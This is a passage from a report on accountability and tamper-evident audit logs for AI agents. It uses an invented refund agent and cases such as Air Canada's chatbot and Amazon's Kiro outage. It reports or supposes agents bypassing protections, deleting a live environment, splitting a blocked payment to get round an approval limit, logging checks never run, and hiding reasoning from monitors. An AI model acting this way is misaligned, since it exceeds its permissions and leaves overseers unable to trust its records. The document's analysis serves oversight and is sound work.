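The second, from 24 November, deals with agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it. The firm has to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. It should also prepare for customers who use their own agents. Before it accepts a payment instruction from a customer's agent,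 it needs to know what the customer has authorised and who would be liable for a mistake.

In its *Mills Review*, the accounting firm Grant Thornton expects most, if not all, senior managers to have some responsibility for overseeing AI, and wants firms to write this into the managers' statements. That makes sense if each statement names particular systems. If ten managers at a bank all have "AI oversight" in their statements, each can assume that another is watching. Firms may be reluctant to add detail while the UK government is trying to reduce the regime's paperwork. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* aims to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust.

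### Blaming the AI in court

A customer's claim is a more likely test of the invented retailer's arrangements, because the retailer is not a bank. An early example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline didn't allow claims after travel and refused to pay.

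Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The correct policy was on another page of the site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know to trust one page over another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

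The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot in that case only gave information. Still, the reasoning applies easily to the refund agent, which both makes promises and pays out money. Air Canada lost because its chatbot invented a promise, and Mohammadi's step-by-step judge missed most promises of that kind.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The person suing must still prove the case, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or shares the blame with others. Shared blame would probably be the most important argument in a case like the retailer's, because several companies are involved in each refund, and the retailer would need evidence of what each company did.

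*Mobley v. Workday* suggests that a supplier can also be liable for decisions its software takes part in. A job applicant sued Workday for discrimination over the software it provides to employers for screening applications. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. This early ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and the software was a screening system rather than an AI agent.

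The ICO took a similar position on 8 October 2026. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) quotes the ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, as saying that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and reached external systems such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

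The statement is firm on principle, but the ICO has not yet turned it into detailed rules. Neely (2026) stresses in *AI agents* that the ICO made enquiries and obtained commitments but imposed no penalties and found nobody in breach. On the same day, the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on how organisations manage the data protection risks of agents, which will inform its guidance and a statutory code of practice. Until those appear, companies know they are responsible for their agents but have less guidance on which safeguards are enough.

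### The Kiro dispute

Even when nobody disputes which company is responsible, people may disagree about who or what inside it was at fault. In mid-December 2025, an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, affected Cost Explorer in one region in mainland China. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineers had also gone ahead without the second person's approval they would normally need.

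Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

Employees also told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*).

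Amazon and the Financial Times mostly agree about the facts of the December outage but differ over its cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But the outage required both a bad choice and permissions that let it take effect, and "user error" covers only the permissions. Both sides' evidence has weaknesses, since Amazon sells Kiro to customers and the Financial Times relied on unnamed employees, some of whom were sceptical of the company's push to use AI.

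Amazon responded to the December incident by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems and adding staff training. Only managers can introduce a rule like that, so the remedy suggests a gap in the company's controls as well as a mistake by one engineer. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a further Financial Times report that Amazon had called a mandatory meeting about several outages. Internal documents described a "trend of incidents", with AI-assisted changes as one of several factors, which makes it harder to treat the December incident as an isolated slip.

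The retailer could make the same mistake. Its matrix has a row for new tools but none for giving the agent wider permissions on tools it already has. If an engineer lends the agent their login to fix a fault in the payment system, the agent may be able to pay €5,000 as easily as €50. The retailer should add a row for changes to permissions, with the engineering lead as R (responsible) and the security lead as A. It should also give the agent its own login.

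### Can one person answer for an agent?

Amazon's explanation shows why people might object to naming one person, since the blame can fall on whoever was at the keyboard. A more basic objection is that no individual can control what an agent does. The refunds manager can't predict every output of the model or read 20,000 cases a day, and depends on suppliers who answer to someone else. Punishing the manager for an error that nobody in that position could have prevented would be unfair and wouldn't prevent similar errors.

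This objection is strong against making someone answer for every result, but weaker against the UK's approach, which judges managers on the steps they took. The refunds manager can't control each payment but does control the agent's instructions, the clerks' workload and the decision to stop the agent. If tests show that clerks reject only 5% of the known-wrong refunds the retailer puts in the queue, and the manager changes nothing, the manager has failed at the job, however unpredictable the model is.

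Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable for an agent, which CMS's *The Mills Review* describes as an open question. A manager might escape blame by producing signed approvals for checks that never worked, or be blamed for a fault that no known check would have found. The FCA's examples of good and poor practice should help. So would asking managers for both paperwork and results, such as the share of test refunds that clerks caught.

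A company could instead accept liability as an organisation without naming anyone. That would be enough to compensate customers, since Moffatt won without identifying any employee at fault. But the clerk on duty wouldn't know whom to call when refunds start going wrong on a Saturday night. A company and an individual can also both be held accountable. TSB paid £48.65 million in fines for its failed IT migration, nearly 600 times as much as Abarca, who was fined for a part of the work that a chief information officer could have done better.

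The retailer can apply the same division to its matrix by asking what each person with an A can change. The refunds manager can rewrite the agent's instructions but can't make the model host accept a higher liability cap or give longer notice of a new model. Those terms need an owner who can renegotiate the contract or end it, such as the finance director.

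## Deciding what the log must record

A refunds manager may need records to show that they took reasonable steps, and a retailer may need them to get its model host to pay for a faulty update. Before the agent starts work, someone has to choose what the log will record.

Engineers tend to log what helps them fix faults, such as error messages and response times. Nian and colleagues instead work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to reach. They write it as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the record's protection against tampering. Each part depends on one of their five conditions:

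| Condition | Auditor's question | How the invented refund log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | It lists a refund without the amount |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | It omits a blocked first attempt |
| Checkable policies | Did the action comply? | It has no record of approvals |
| Attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent but not the manager who authorised it |
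| Integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | An engineer can edit old entries unnoticed |

A log can list every action and still lack the details people need from it. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details it keeps for each one. If the refund agent's log recorded only action names, it would list all 15 actions in the kettle case but not show how much money went out.

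A log that covers the whole run includes retries, blocked attempts, approvals and hand-offs, which ordinary logs often leave out. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay a customer €380, and the payment service blocks the payment because no clerk has approved it. The agent then pays the same customer €190 twice. If the log left out the blocked attempt, a reviewer would see two ordinary refunds and couldn't tell that the agent had got around the approval limit.

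Attribution means tracing an action from whatever carried it out back to the person who authorised it. A simple chain can miss that the payment also depended on the fraud agent's result. Nian and colleagues observe that a typical trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on, so the retailer should record that link explicitly. Integrity supports the other four conditions and depends on techniques such as hash chains and signatures, which must be in place when the system writes the entry.

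Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that five conditions are enough. None of the five covers location, for example. Under their scheme, the log needs a field for the country where a supplier processed the data only when the company has a rule about it. The scheme also covers only rules that a program can check. Whether a reply to a customer contained an invented promise depends on the reply's meaning, so the retailer has to keep the reply itself for someone to read.

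### How one missing field can defeat an audit

When an auditor checks a rule against a log, the answer can be "complied", "violated" or "undecidable". Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let S be the steps in the run whose records could help decide it. Nian and colleagues prove that if the log lacks some field in F for every step in S, the rule is undecidable from that log, because a decision needs every field in F.

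The invented retailer requires prior approval for refunds above €200. To check that a refund followed this rule, an auditor needs the amount, the approval, and the times of both the approval and the payment. If the log described every payment in detail but contained no approvals, the auditor couldn't tell whether any of these refunds had followed the rule, however many other events were logged. At 400 large refunds a day, that would leave 73,200 payments unchecked after 183 days.

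Taken literally, the proposition is slightly too strong. A €40 refund complies with the rule whether or not anyone approved it, so the auditor can clear the other 19,600 cases a day from the amount alone. But the rule exists to control the large payments. The auditor might also find the missing approvals in the payment service's records, if the retailer's contract gives access to them.

A blank approval field is not much better than a missing one, because it could mean that nobody approved the refund, that the refund didn't need approval, or that the logging failed. For small refunds, the retailer should write "not required" instead. Nian and colleagues raise the same problem for whole phases of a run and suggest explicit markers where each phase starts and ends.

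This suggests writing down the rules first and then listing the fields each one needs. For the gift-card refund in *LedgerAgent*, the log would need both the original payment method and the one the agent used. An engineer who started from the payment tool's output would probably record only the method the agent used.

### A record for one refund

The kettle refund needed no approval, so a larger one makes a better example. In this invented record, the agent refunds €240 to a customer in Germany for a faulty coffee machine:

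| Field | Entry | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Record and case | Record 9 of case 88213 | Finds the rest of the run |
| Time | 14 January, 10:42:07 UTC | Puts events in order |
| Agent and version | Refund agent, copy 12; software 4.2; model 7.1; instructions 57 | Finds other cases with the same fault |
| Authorising person | Refunds manager, staff number 3041 | Identifies who put the agent in charge |
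| Delegation chain | Refunds manager → refund agent → payment service | Shows whose authority the agent used |
| Tool | "Issue refund", version 2 | Shows what the agent could do |
| Arguments | Order 51790; €240; original card | Shows what the agent asked for |
| Result | Accepted; payment reference P-6628 | Leads to the payment service's record |
| Policy decision | Allowed under refund policy 12, based on records 4 (eligible) and 6 (no sign of fraud) | Shows which rule applied and why |
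| Approval | Refund clerk, staff number 3177, at 10:41:52 | Decides the €200 rule |
| Retries | Second attempt; payment service blocked the first at 10:39:10 for lack of approval | Distinguishes a proper retry from a way around the rule |
| Processing region | Payment: Germany; model: United States | Shows which location rules to check |

The record needs three version numbers because three parties can change how the agent behaves. Developers update the software, the engineering lead edits the instructions, and the host replaces the model. If a new line in the instructions caused wrong refunds, a log with only the software version would show no change on the day the refunds started.

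The times show that the clerk approved the payment 15 seconds before it went out, so the approval was prior. The approval came nearly three minutes after the block, which suggests that the clerk at least had time to look. An auditor needs to identify both the authorising person, who is the manager who set up the arrangement, and the approver, who is the clerk who approved this one payment.

The region field is weaker evidence than the log's other fields because the retailer can't see where its suppliers' computers are and can only record what the suppliers report.

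### Where to capture events

The retailer can record events inside the agent's software, at a gateway that tool calls pass through, or in the systems that receive the calls, and each location provides different information.

The agent's own software has access to the most detail, including the instructions, the model's output and any plans that the agent dropped. But *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) finds that current agent frameworks apply logging inconsistently, scatter authorisation checks through the code and often have no cost controls. Yu proposes a wrapper that developers attach to each relevant function, so that the same code logs the action before it starts, after it finishes and whenever it fails. If the software crashes halfway through a payment, the entry made beforehand may be the only sign that the payment started.

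A gateway sits between the model and the tool, so it can record a call even if the agent's developer forgot to log it. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a gateway some of them built, blocked all 48 prepared attacks in tests and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. That delay is negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a gateway that checked all 300,000 of the invented retailer's daily actions would raise 3,600 false alarms. The retailer would do better to record everything at the gateway but block only on a few fixed rules, such as the €200 limit.

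Aegis identified the immediate caller but not the full delegation chain. A gateway also misses any call that bypasses it, such as when the agent uses an engineer's login to reach the payment service directly.

The payment service has little information about the case, but it records what money left the account, and the agent can't edit those records. The retailer can compare them with the gateway's records every night. If the gateway lists 18,000 refunds and the payment service lists 18,003, someone needs to find the other three.

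The agent's own account should never be the only record. An agent at Mohammadi's support desk could skip the eligibility check and still write "eligibility confirmed" in a case note. That note is model output, and nothing ties it to an actual check, so an entry from the eligibility tool is much better evidence. If logging is a tool that the model may choose to call, the agent can also fail to call it.

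### Whose authority the agent used

The fields for the agent and the authorising person are only as reliable as the logins behind them. If the refund agent uses an engineer's login, the payment service will record the engineer's name, and an auditor may blame the engineer for what the agent did. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that sharing credentials between people or agents creates gaps in accountability, especially in areas such as financial transactions, where the parties need proof of who did what. It says each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

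Signed delegation lets an agent act for someone without pretending to be them. For the invented refund agent, it could work like this:

1. The retailer's identity system issues a token, a short digital document stating that the refund agent may pay refunds of up to €200 on the refunds manager's authority until 31 January. The system signs the token with a secret key.
2. The agent attaches the token to each payment request, along with proof of its own identity.
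3. The payment service uses a matching public key to check that the token is genuine, then checks the limit and the expiry date.
4. When the refund agent hands a case to the fraud agent, the identity system issues a narrower token that allows the fraud agent to read one customer's refund history for ten minutes.

For the coffee machine, the clerk's approval would create a separate token for a single payment of €240. The log stores each token's identifier, so an auditor can verify the delegation chain instead of trusting a name someone typed into a field.

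The Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents a framework by Tobin South and colleagues that lets people delegate authority to agents and restrict its scope. Nian and colleagues object that it covers authorisation but not the rest of the run. A valid token proves that the refund agent was allowed to pay €150, but it doesn't prove that the customer was owed that amount or show that a mistake by the fraud agent led to the payment.

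Some basic design questions also remain open. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asks whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or change with each task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), but NIST's project to demonstrate working methods was still being planned in November. The retailer can avoid choosing between fixed and changing identities by recording both a permanent identifier for the refund agent and a temporary one for the copy that handled the case.

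### Existing formats

Any existing format would need additions to produce the coffee-machine record. The most widely supported starting point is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common names for the data that software emits about its own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. A span is a timed record of one operation, and related spans form a tree, so an engineer can see which tool calls belonged to which run.

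The conventions are still in development. Greptime (2026), a database company, traces changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. An auditor who searches six months of logs under the new name would miss the older entries, so the retailer should store the version of the conventions with each record. The tools in this area serve engineers, which is a larger limitation. Nian and colleagues conclude that these tools do not address attribution or integrity.

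*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format specifically for auditing. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard. This version was due to expire on 29 September 2026. The format requires 11 fields in every record, including the time, the agent and its version, the type of action, the outcome and a link to the previous record. The possible outcomes include "denied" and "escalated" as well as "success" and "failure", which helps the log cover the whole run.

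But Sharif's format doesn't record enough to check compliance with the €200 rule. To protect privacy, it stores a hash of a tool call's arguments instead of the arguments themselves. A hash can confirm that a given text is the original but doesn't contain the text, so the refund amount is missing. The format has an optional field for cases where a person intervened or overrode the agent, but no required field for an ordinary approval. Its optional "jurisdiction" field records whose law governs the action, which may not be that of the country where a supplier processed the data. The retailer would have to keep the arguments and approvals elsewhere and use the hashes to check them.

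The hashes may also protect less than they appear to. If a snooper knows everything about a refund of up to €500 except the amount, a computer can try all 50,000 possible amounts in under a second.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools and data. Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, credits its latest release with letting companies decide centrally which agents may reach which systems, but criticises it for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) schedules the existing logging feature for removal and points developers to OpenTelemetry or ordinary error output. This is a limited loss because, as the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes it, the feature only passed log messages from a tool's server to the agent's side.

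Duraphe is right about logging but a little harsh about tracing. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains that the release standardises the names of the identifiers sent with a tool call, so one trace can follow the call from the agent's software to the tool's server and on to other systems. This would help the hypothetical retailer match its records with the payment service's. Someone still has to store the records, and the identifiers don't show who approved anything.

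| Format | Status | What it supplies | What the retailer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | In development | Common names and timings for agent runs and tool calls | Approvals, authorising person, policy decision, tamper protection |
| Agent Audit Trail | Individual draft | Required fields for agent, version, action and outcome | Arguments, approvals, authorising person, processing region |
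| MCP | In wide use | Access control; identifiers that follow a tool call | The log itself |

The retailer should probably use OpenTelemetry's names where they exist and add its own fields for the rest. Engineers already have tools that read the format, and translating a few field names later is much easier than recovering approvals that nobody recorded.

### The agent's stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not match how the model reached its decision, as Reed and colleagues warn. Experiments in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) support this warning. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's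 R1 in 39%.

Both models are now old, and quiz questions differ from refund decisions. Stated reasoning can also be more reliable on hard tasks. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble hiding their intentions when they needed the written steps to solve the problem. This is of little help to the retailer, because a current model can decide most refunds without writing anything down.

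An agent's stated reasoning is still worth keeping because it can point to problems. If the refund agent writes that it will skip the eligibility check to save time, someone should investigate. But reasoning that raises no suspicion doesn't rule out a problem, and an auditor shouldn't accept it as proof that a check took place.

Running the case again gives better evidence of why an agent acted than the explanation it wrote. Suppose an auditor suspects that the agent paid an ineligible customer because the customer threatened to leave a bad review. The auditor can run the case 50 times with the threat and 50 times without it, using a dummy payment tool. If the agent pays 45 times with the threat and five times without it, the threat made the difference, whatever reason the agent gave. A single rerun would prove little, because the same input can lead to different actions. The test requires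 the customer's full message, the exact instructions and tool results, and the same version of the model. The model is the hardest to obtain, because the host may have retired it.

### How much to keep

Storage is rarely a good reason to leave out fields. The invented retailer's agents take 300,000 actions a day, or 54.9 million in 183 days, about the six months for which the EU's AI Act makes deployers of high-risk systems keep logs. A structured record like the one for the coffee machine takes up roughly 2 KB, so six months of records take about 110 GB, which fits on a laptop. Keeping the full text behind each action, at 50 KB per action, takes about 2.7 TB. That fits on one ordinary hard drive, although backups and search indexes could multiply it several times.

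Much of the larger figure may be repetition. For each action, the harness sends the model the instructions again, along with everything that has happened so far. Suppose the instructions take up 18 KB and each of the 15 actions adds 4 KB of new text. The case history in the model's input reaches 60 KB by the last action and averages 32 KB over the run. With the instructions, the average input is 50 KB per action. If the retailer stores each new piece of text and each version of the instructions only once, a case needs 60 KB. The 3.66 million cases then take up about 220 GB instead of 2.7 TB, without losing any text.

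Privacy is a better reason to keep less data. Full transcripts contain customers' names, messages and purchase histories, and anyone who breaks into the log gets all of them. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but acknowledge they haven't established which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

The information lost through selective logging depends on how the retailer chooses what to log. If it keeps a random 1% of cases, it has 200 a day, enough over a few weeks to estimate how often the agent skips a common step. But when a customer complains about a particular refund, there is a 99% chance that no record exists. The sample also loses almost all patterns across cases. The chance that it includes all five claims from the customer who claimed €190 five times in a month is one in ten billion. Sampling customers instead of cases would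 at least keep each chosen customer's claims together.

Keeping only errors is worse, because an agent that skips the eligibility check produces no error message. Keeping only refunds above €200 would miss all five €190 claims. Dropping the lookups would remove five of the 15 entries in the kettle case, but the retailer would need those entries if a customer's data leaked, because they show which customer records the agents opened.

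A better compromise is to keep the short record of every action for the whole period and the full transcript of every case for, say, 30 days. After that, the retailer keeps transcripts only for cases with a complaint, a blocked action or a human approval, plus a random sample. If a customer first complains about a small refund on day 40, the auditor can still check the amount, the eligibility result and the rule that applied, but probably can't read the customer's message or run the case again. The retailer should look at how late its complaints usually arrive before settling on 30 days.

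## Protecting the log and keeping it as the law requires

An auditor can't rely on a log that the people it implicates could have edited, even if it contains every field the auditor needs. Suppose an engineer at the invented retailer lets through a €240 refund that no clerk approved, then changes the log entry to €190, which is below the approval limit. In an ordinary database, the change takes seconds and may leave no trace.

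Nian and colleagues rank logs on a four-level scale by how well they resist such changes:

| Level | Protection | How someone could still change the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing reveals a change | Edit the entry |
| 1: append-only | The storage system refuses to delete or reorder entries | Get around the storage system, for example as its administrator |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before | Edit the entry, then recompute all the later fingerprints |
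| 3: signed | A digital signature lets outsiders check the entries | Steal the signing key, or already hold it |

A hash chain on a disk that the engineer controls gives less protection than append-only storage run by another company, because the engineer can recompute the whole chain. So the retailer needs to know who controls the log as well as which technique it uses. Most work on agents doesn't address this choice. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two protected their records cryptographically or made tampering visible.

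### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint depends on the record itself and on the fingerprint of the record before it. A toy version makes the arithmetic easy to follow. To get each fingerprint, multiply the previous one by 17, add the refund amount and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from the number 1:

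| Record | Refund | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40 | 1 | 57 |
| 2 | €240 | 57 | 209 |
| 3 | €15 | 209 | 568 |

The engineer changes record 2 to €190. Its fingerprint should now be 159 (17 × 57 + 190 = 1,159), but record 3 still contains 209, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. To hide the edit, the engineer has to put 159 into record 3, which changes that record's fingerprint from 568 to 718, and then redo every later record. A computer can do this for a whole day's log in seconds. After that, the edit shows only if someone has kept the number 568 where the engineer can't change it.

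The toy formula is easy to defeat, since a refund of €1,240 gives the same fingerprint as one of €240. Real logs generally use SHA-256, a function that produces a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

Deleting the end of a log is easier than editing the middle, because records 1 and 2 still form an unbroken chain without record 3. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that a short test of a signed log detected altered entries and forged signatures but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a hash chain alone detected 88.2% of tampering attempts. When the system also certified the latest fingerprint, it detected all 2,000.

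A detection rate like 88.2% depends on how many of the test attacks hit the end of the log. Someone who wants to hide a payment made a minute ago will attack the end, so the retailer should treat it as a known weakness even if the overall rate looks fairly good.

### Proving that one record belongs to the log

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one refund without seeing the other 299,999 actions from that day, which contain other customers' data. When the day ends, the retailer's system pairs up the 300,000 record fingerprints and hashes each pair together, which leaves 150,000. It repeats this until, after 19 rounds, only one fingerprint remains. This is called the root, and it changes if any record changes.

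To prove that the €240 refund belongs to the day's log, the retailer gives the auditor the record and the partner fingerprint from each round. The auditor hashes the record, combines it with the first partner, combines the result with the second, and so on. If the nineteenth result matches the root, the record was in the log. The proof is 19 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 608 bytes. A day with twice as many actions would need one more fingerprint.

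This works only if the auditor can trust the root. If the retailer can replace the root, it can build a new tree around the false record and supply an equally valid proof.

### Who should hold the roots and the keys

A digital signature solves part of the problem. The logging system can sign each record or root, just as the identity system signs the agent's tokens, so the engineer can't sign a rewritten log without the secret key. But the retailer holds that key, and a supplier in a dispute may suspect the retailer itself of rewriting the log. The retailer could even keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to the supplier and the other to a regulator.

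The usual answer is anchoring, which means leaving each root with someone outside the company soon after the system computes it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares five arrangements. One has no anchor, so an auditor has to trust the company. In the other four, the company gives the other side a signed summary, publishes the root in a third party's append-only public list (a transparency log), gets a timestamping authority to sign it, or writes it to a public blockchain.

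With a blockchain, two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on an intermediary they both trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where companies have agreed on such an intermediary. The invented retailer knows its four suppliers in advance and can name a timestamping authority in their contracts, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain.

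The retailer needs to decide how often to anchor, because anyone who takes over the logging machine can rewrite whatever it has recorded since the last anchor. With hourly anchors, that could be up to about 12,500 actions. Anchoring after every 100 records would cut the exposed period to about 29 seconds. At the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, this would cost about $2,500 a year on a layer-2 network, which bundles transactions before settling them on a main blockchain. Writing the same roots directly to Ethereum would cost about $7.5 million a year.

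The signing key needs an owner in the responsibility matrix. The security lead is a better choice than the engineering lead or the refunds manager, who shouldn't own it because the log may contain evidence of their mistakes. The key should be kept in a separate service that signs records but never releases the key. The log-storage company should hold copies of the records but not the key. The retailer also has to keep its old public keys for as long as it keeps the logs they verify. If someone steals the signing key in March, the anchors made before then still show which earlier records are genuine.

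### What protection costs

Protecting the log slows the agent down very little. Aegis, the gateway that Nian and colleagues used, signs each record and chains it to the previous one, which puts it at level 3 of their scale. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and at most 23.1 for 99%. These times include a network round trip and the policy checks, so signing and chaining alone take less time. If all 15 actions in the kettle refund went through such a gateway, the delays would add up to roughly an eighth of a second.

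Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead of each layer of protection separately. For every action, their recorder stores what the model proposed, which policies applied, who approved it, what ran and what changed, along with the sources, software versions and delegation behind it. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because the provider may forbid customers to log it. The recorder chains the records, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them, links each root to the previous one and anchors the result on a blockchain.

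They tested it on simulated agents taking up to 10,000 actions, with 30 runs for the timings. A plain log took a median of 20.3 microseconds per record and 272 bytes of storage. The full system took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. About one record in 100 took far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close a batch and sign the anchor, which a live system could do in the background. For the retailer, the extra 240 bytes per action add up to about 13 GB over six months.

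Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a 10,000-record log at ten positions, including the last two records. The share of attacks that each version exposed was:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | Anchored as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
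| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain's result is 90% because it missed one position in ten, the last record. The forked log in the bottom row is the strongest reason for anchoring, because each version of the log passes every internal check.

The results have limited generality. All but 38 of the actions were simulated, and the team used those 38, taken from real coding agents, only to check the timings. The team also didn't test its recorder against timestamping or signed summaries. The 100% result for deletions depends on the evidence surviving the attack. If an intruder controls the machine and cuts off the end of the log, the auditor needs a copy stored elsewhere.

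The recorder's structured fields also made searches more precise. A text search for checks on a dangerous command returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the right record.

### What cryptography cannot show

A signature shows that a record hasn't changed since the system signed it, but not that the record was true. If a fault makes the refund agent's software log €190 whenever it pays €240, the hash chain will preserve the incorrect €190. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the same limit for break-ins. Anchors protect records made before the attack, but an intruder who controls the whole machine can have false new entries signed like any others.

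A signature also cannot show that the system recorded every action. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their design, because their recorder never receives actions that bypass it. The audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, omitted some activity until the company fixed the problem in August 2025. Signing that log would not have revealed the missing entries.

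Finding missing records requires evidence from outside the log, such as the nightly comparison with the payment service. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents, describes a harder test that its developers plan to run. They will deliberately restart the gateway and cause outages, then count how many of the calls seen by the receiving systems have a matching log record. Their target is 100%, and they would treat any gap as a defect. The test has no results yet, but the retailer could run the same one with dummy refunds in an afternoon.

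The retailer can also make unlogged payments harder. If the payment service rejects any request that lacks the number of a signed log record, an agent that bypasses the log can't pay anyone. The drawback is that refunds stop whenever the logging system fails, which is acceptable for a retailer but might not be for a hospital. This method doesn't prevent unlogged lookups in the retailer's own database unless the database enforces the same rule.

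### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, so they would probably apply to the refund agent only if it also decided which customers may pay in instalments. The retailer would then have the duties of both provider and deployer:

| Article | Who | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
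| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

The December 2027 dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit. The rules start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

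Systems already in use on the start date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A retailer that launched its instalment agent in November 2027 to avoid the logging duties would probably not avoid them for long, because companies often replace an agent's model or tools, and a regulator could treat a large enough replacement as a significant design change.

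Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, but the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page doesn't support the common claim that the logs must be tamper-evident. The article doesn't mention tampering, hashes or signatures. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose own product would benefit from a requirement for cryptographic protection, also conclude that the article doesn't prescribe any. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its release and to monitor its operation. Remote biometric identification systems have a more detailed list, which includes the time of each use and the people who verified the results.

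Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and Article 15 sets cybersecurity requirements. A regulator could more easily defend the weaker claim that a log of credit decisions falls short of both if any engineer can rewrite it. Append-only storage with restricted access might be enough to meet that objection, though future standards may require more. A company that buys a hash-chained log should therefore do so for its value as evidence, not because Article 12 requires one.

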